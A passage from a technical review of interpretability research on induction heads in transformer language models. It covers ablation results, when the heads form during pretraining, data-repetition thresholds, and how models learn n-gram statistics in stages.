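Switching off individual heads is a more direct test. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave synthetic token sequences to pretrained models and set the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted at chance level, while a 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect, so these models evidently need their induction heads to learn such sequences from the prompt. Like the attention-blocking experiment described earlier, though, this one can't show whether the heads average or copy.

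A dispute over a related task involves the same distinction. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), researchers arranged unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid or ring and prompted Llama-3.1-8B with random walks between neighbouring words. Such a walk is a Markov chain of order 1. As the prompt grew, the model's accuracy rose sharply and its internal vectors for the words took on the layout of the graph. The researchers interpreted this as the model inferring the structure of the whole graph.

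*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 blog post, offers a simpler explanation, which is that the model can copy a word that followed the current word earlier in the walk. Any such word is a neighbour of the current one, so the answer is always valid. Switching off the heads of the induction circuit substantially reduced performance. Because any neighbour counts as correct, the task requires much less than predicting a random chain, where the model must also get the probabilities right.

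Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that both mechanisms operate. They mixed walks on a grid and a ring over the same 16 words and found both layouts at once, in separate directions of Llama's vectors. They argue that copying alone would produce a single blended layout. When they inserted the last position's vector from a grid prompt into a run on a ring prompt, the model's predictions moved towards the grid's connections, including ones absent from the ring prompt.

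But the grid prompt had up to 1,400 tokens in which to show those connections, and an induction head could already have written the resulting predictions into the vector before the researchers moved it. In their second intervention, they instead added the average difference between grid and ring vectors to the model's vector on ring prompts. This recovered 45% of the gap between the two graphs' predictions, while adding random directions had almost no effect. The intervention worked much less well for connections missing from the prompt, which copying can't supply.

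## Induction heads in language-model pretraining: what matches the small models

The tests in the previous section used finished language models. Researchers have also compared language models at many points during pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

Text differs from random Markov chains in three ways that affect any comparison. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, while the Markov tasks mostly have two to ten states, so most possible token pairs never occur in a given context. Many patterns in text hold across documents, so a model can store them in its weights, but it can't do this when every sequence has a new chain. A language model learns grammar, facts and set phrases at the same time, so a single circuit affects only part of its loss.

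The large vocabulary also means that a good predictor of text has to give a few matches much more weight than the flat prior does. Suppose the current token has occurred twice before and the same token followed both times. With three states, the flat prior's add-one formula gives that successor a probability of 3/5. With 50,257 tokens, it gives 3/50,259, or 0.00006, which is far too low for text. To reach a probability of one half, the formula would have to add about 0.00004 to each count instead of 1.

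### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers at many points in training. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the loss on the 50th token of a text and the loss on the 500th, averaged over many texts. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which is 1–2% of the way through for the large models.

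In the same window, some heads' prefix-matching scores rose abruptly on the repeated-sequence test from the section on the circuit. The loss curve also had a small bump there but flattened steadily through the rest of training. One-layer models had neither the bump nor induction heads.

Induction heads also form suddenly and need two layers in models trained on text. But these models do not show the long plateau that comes first in the Markov runs. In those runs, the loss stays at the unigram predictor's level because the model has nothing left to learn except the induction head, whereas in text it keeps falling before and after the bump.

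Olsson and colleagues also compared predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the window. The models got better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. They got worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A bigram predictor that counted only within the paragraph would make the same mistake.

To find out whether induction heads cause the improvement, the researchers removed individual heads from trained models. They graded their evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute some of a model's in-context learning and that they contribute most of it:

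| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with feedforward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of it | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. The researchers did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and for some large models they had only 15 snapshots from all of training. They also point out that a model may learn to combine layers in general at this point in training, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. The later experiments with larger models described above show that some tasks depend on induction heads, but not that most in-context learning does.

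After the window, the difference in loss between early and late tokens stayed at about 0.4 nats. In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for nearly all of this difference through the end of training. Park and colleagues saw induction heads give way to retrieval in models trained on a limited set of chains, but no similar shift was seen in these runs. Text may be closer to the task with a new chain in every sequence, since each document brings new names and phrases. The mechanism could still have changed while the difference stayed constant, because the loss on the 50th token kept falling.

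### When the heads form

Researchers had reported very different times for the window, from 64 million to 3 billion tokens. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* explains much of this spread by two training settings. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, and added six public Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted three straight segments to the curve of the best head's prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the moment of formation. Across 35 models, the number of updates before that moment was approximately

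$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where B is the batch size, meaning the number of sequences per update, and C is the context size, meaning the number of tokens per sequence. The number of tokens read by then is U·B·C. Doubling the context size therefore cuts the updates by about 35% but raises the number of tokens by about 30%. Doubling the batch size cuts the updates by 23% and raises the tokens by 55%.

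The researchers repeated six of the settings with three random seeds each. The table sets the formula's predictions beside the measured times:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates, formula | Updates, measured | Tokens read, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 | 94 million |
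| 128 | 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 426 million |

The formula gets the broad pattern right but can be off by a third. When the researchers fitted it to 28 of the models at a time and used it to predict the other seven, it explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the number of updates.

Model size had no measurable effect on when induction heads formed. When the researchers added it to the formula, its exponent was −0.003, with a wide margin of error on either side of zero. Above 350 million parameters, the evidence comes from the Pythia models, which all had the same batch and context sizes. The formula predicts that their induction heads form at about step 400, and the nearest saved checkpoints are from steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so differences in timing smaller than these gaps could go unnoticed.

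In language-model pretraining, induction heads formed earlier when sequences were longer, which is the opposite of the small-model results. In Gibson, Cui and Reddy's theory, the time before the heads form grows as N/log N for sequences of length N, and Muşat and colleagues found that it grows with the square of the length. One likely reason for the difference is that longer stretches of text contain many more repeated token pairs, whereas in a three-state chain nearly every pair is a repeat at any length. Longer sequences also put more tokens into each update.

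This advantage may not continue at longer contexts. Between context sizes of 1,024 and 2,048, the measured number of updates fell by only 11%, while the formula predicts 35%. In runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the heads seemed to form later again at the largest context sizes. The researchers suggest that a longer context also makes the right token harder to find, and that this eventually outweighs the benefits, but they have not tested this explanation.

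### How much repetition is enough

The same researchers describe repetition in training data with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeats whose next token also followed an earlier occurrence. In the sequence 1 2 1 2 2 1 3 1 2 1 from the first section, seven of the ten tokens are repeats, and four of those seven begin a pair that has occurred before. The frequency is 0.7 and the reliability is about 0.57.

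To vary the two separately, the researchers generated sequences of 64 tokens from the token-pair statistics of real text, with a vocabulary of 10,000. They imposed the chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each sequence and trained a model for each of 60 combinations. Induction heads formed only when reliability exceeded a boundary that depended on frequency, approximately

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

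The reliability boundary is about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5, 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Very short contexts were also not enough in natural text. Models trained on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads, and more than 95% of those contexts contained no repeated pair.

The Markov task lies far inside the boundary. A 100-token sequence over three states has a frequency of 0.97 and, once all nine possible pairs have occurred, a reliability of about 0.93. The boundary therefore predicts the induction heads that Edelman and colleagues found, although it was derived using a vocabulary thousands of times larger.

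Edelman and colleagues suggest that useful token frequencies delay induction heads, but nobody has properly tested this in text. The closest evidence suggests the opposite. In a further experiment, the researchers generated data from artificial Markov chains whose tokens were either equally common or unevenly distributed. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when a few tokens were very common, most were rare, and the tokens fell into groups with similar successors. But uneven frequencies were not enough without the groups, and the experiment measured whether heads formed, not how long they took.

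### Stored statistics, from simple to complex

A language model can learn two kinds of bigram statistics. Corpus statistics describe the whole training text, for example how often "Dursley" follows "Mrs". Context statistics describe only the model's current input. An induction head computes context statistics, while most studies of text-trained models measure corpus statistics.

Language models learn corpus statistics in order of complexity. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that predictions early in training approach the corpus's token frequencies, then its bigram probabilities, and later move away from both. The divergence from the bigram probabilities starts to fall during the unigram phase, mainly because unigram and bigram predictions are similar. The KL curves of the Markov models overlap in the same way.

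*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares a model's predictions with those of rules that look up the last few tokens in the training text. A rule can keep a token, drop it, or let any token stand in its place, which gives 378 distinct rules for up to seven tokens of context. Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and found the closest rule for each prediction at many points in training. The distance to rules with up to four tokens of context fell and then rose, while the distance to rules with six or seven tokens kept falling.

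At the end of training, the model's most likely token matched that of the closest rule for up to 79% of predictions, and for 68% with a larger model on Wikipedia. But Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the model's prediction. A single rule chosen in advance, which always used the longest context found in the training text, matched the model 57% of the time. Nguyen therefore presents the rules as a description of the predictions, not an explanation of how the model makes them.

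In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) extended the comparison to 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They correlated each model's log probabilities for words with n-gram probabilities from its training text. The correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

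Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers but update a state as they read, went through the same phases as the transformer. All three models were trained on the same text in the same order, and after the first 80 training updates their predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher. The order of the phases therefore cannot come from how attention heads form.

The language models in these studies, like the small models, tend to learn simple statistics before complex ones, but the statistics differ from those that the Markov task isolates. The small-model work of Yüksel and colleagues is a closer parallel. Their transformer stored a single fixed chain and learned its dependencies one group at a time.

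Some of the storage takes place in attention heads. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) finds that several heads in a two-layer attention-only model trained on text mostly complete common phrases, and one specialises in phrases with prepositions, such as "plenty of room" and "Chamber of Commerce". A two-layer model trained on Markov chains needs its heads only for counting.

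### Counts from the context

It is much less clear whether language models also first predict from the context's unigram statistics and then from its bigram statistics. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) comes closest to measuring this. The researchers built unigram and bigram models from Pythia's training text, generated sequences of 2,049 tokens from them, and tracked how the loss of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model changed with position in the sequence. A loss that falls along the sequence indicates in-context learning. On the unigram sequences, some in-context learning appeared by step 1,000 and more after step 8,000, while on the bigram sequences it appeared only after step 8,000.

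The order matches the Markov runs, but the mechanism may differ. All the bigram sequences came from one chain, the average of the whole corpus, so a model that has stored the corpus statistics doesn't need to estimate the transitions from context. It only has to recognise that the sequence isn't normal text and apply its stored bigram probabilities, which is closer to retrieval than to estimation. The timing also suggests that something other than induction-head formation is responsible, since by the formula above induction heads should form at about step 400 in this model.

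A direct test would run Pythia's saved checkpoints on sequences from newly sampled Markov chains and measure the KL divergence between their predictions and those of the context's unigram and bigram predictors, as Edelman and colleagues did with small models. None of these studies ran this test, so the order of in-context stages remains untested in models trained on text.

There is better evidence that the circuit starts to form before it affects predictions. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), a small transformer trained on text learned corpus bigrams during its first 900 updates and common longer n-grams from then until about update 6,500. During that second stage, the heads that later became previous-token heads and induction heads began to read from and write to the same directions of the residual stream, but the model's outputs and attention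 patterns did not yet show any measurable sign of the induction circuit. Gibson, Cui and Reddy found similar hidden progress in their simplified model, where the two important weights grew during the unigram plateau, well before the loss dropped.

### Matching more than one token

The transformer in *In-Context Language Learning* whose head matched two tokens at once was trained on random formal languages, not on text. Further experiments suggest that such heads account for much of what these models do. A 12-layer transformer's predictions were closer to those of a trigram predictor that counted within the prompt (total variation distance 0.21) than to the true probabilities of the language (0.36). A two-layer model was closer to a bigram predictor than to the trigram one. The best match for the 12-layer model, at 0.16, was a small network that learned to combine the unigram, bigram and trigram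 frequencies from the prompt.

The researchers also trained decoders to predict n-gram statistics from the models' internal vectors. Transformers encoded bigram and trigram frequencies more accurately than recurrent and convolutional models did, but they had no clear advantage in encoding raw counts. This is consistent with a circuit built from attention, because attention returns averages.

To see whether these heads help with text, the researchers built them into language models by hand. Each built-in head has a fixed attention pattern that spreads its weight equally over every token that came after a match, and only the processing of the result is learned. The researchers put heads that match one, two and three tokens in place of the second layer and the second-to-last layer of models with 340 million parameters, keeping the size of the models the same. They trained the models on 7 billion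 tokens of text and measured perplexity:

| Model | Without the heads | With the heads | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 | 6.7% |
| RetNet (linear attention) | 16.55 | 15.86 | 4.2% |
| GLA (gated linear attention) | 15.65 | 15.24 | 2.6% |

This lowers the transformer's loss by about 0.07 nats per token. In the GLA model, heads that matched a single token reduced perplexity by only 0.7%, so most of the benefit came from longer matches.

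Matching longer contexts is therefore useful in natural text, as it is in higher-order Markov chains. The improvement also means that the ordinary transformer had not fully learned to do this by itself, at least at this size and after this much training. The improvement is not evidence that trained models contain heads that weight all matches equally. The researchers did not compare their heads with ones that copy only the latest match, so they cannot say how much of the benefit comes from averaging.

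### Averaging and partial matches in text-trained models

D'Angelo and colleagues trained all their models on Markov chains. Their account of soft matching, in which a head also attends to contexts that match only in part, has not been tested in models trained on text. The best indirect evidence comes from heads in large language models, described in the section on the circuit, that paid extra attention to tokens after a one-token match and still more after longer matches, as soft matching predicts.

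That pattern is an average over many heads, though, and most of them may not be induction heads. Some heads may match one token and others three, which would give the same average even if no single head matched softly. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure one head's attention after matches of different lengths, then change the context and check whether its output follows the predicted mixture.

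Olsson and colleagues suggest that heads in large models also match tokens that are similar but not identical, a broader kind of soft matching. They found heads that copy literally but also complete more abstract patterns. Similarity between tokens plays no role in a random Markov chain, where the states have no meaning.

D'Angelo and colleagues also describe another kind of smoothing, where attention to the start token pulls the prediction towards uniform. This probably works differently in text, because a uniform guess over 50,257 tokens would be nearly useless. When the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in language models attend to the start token, they contribute nothing, so the prediction comes from the rest of the network and the corpus statistics stored in its weights.
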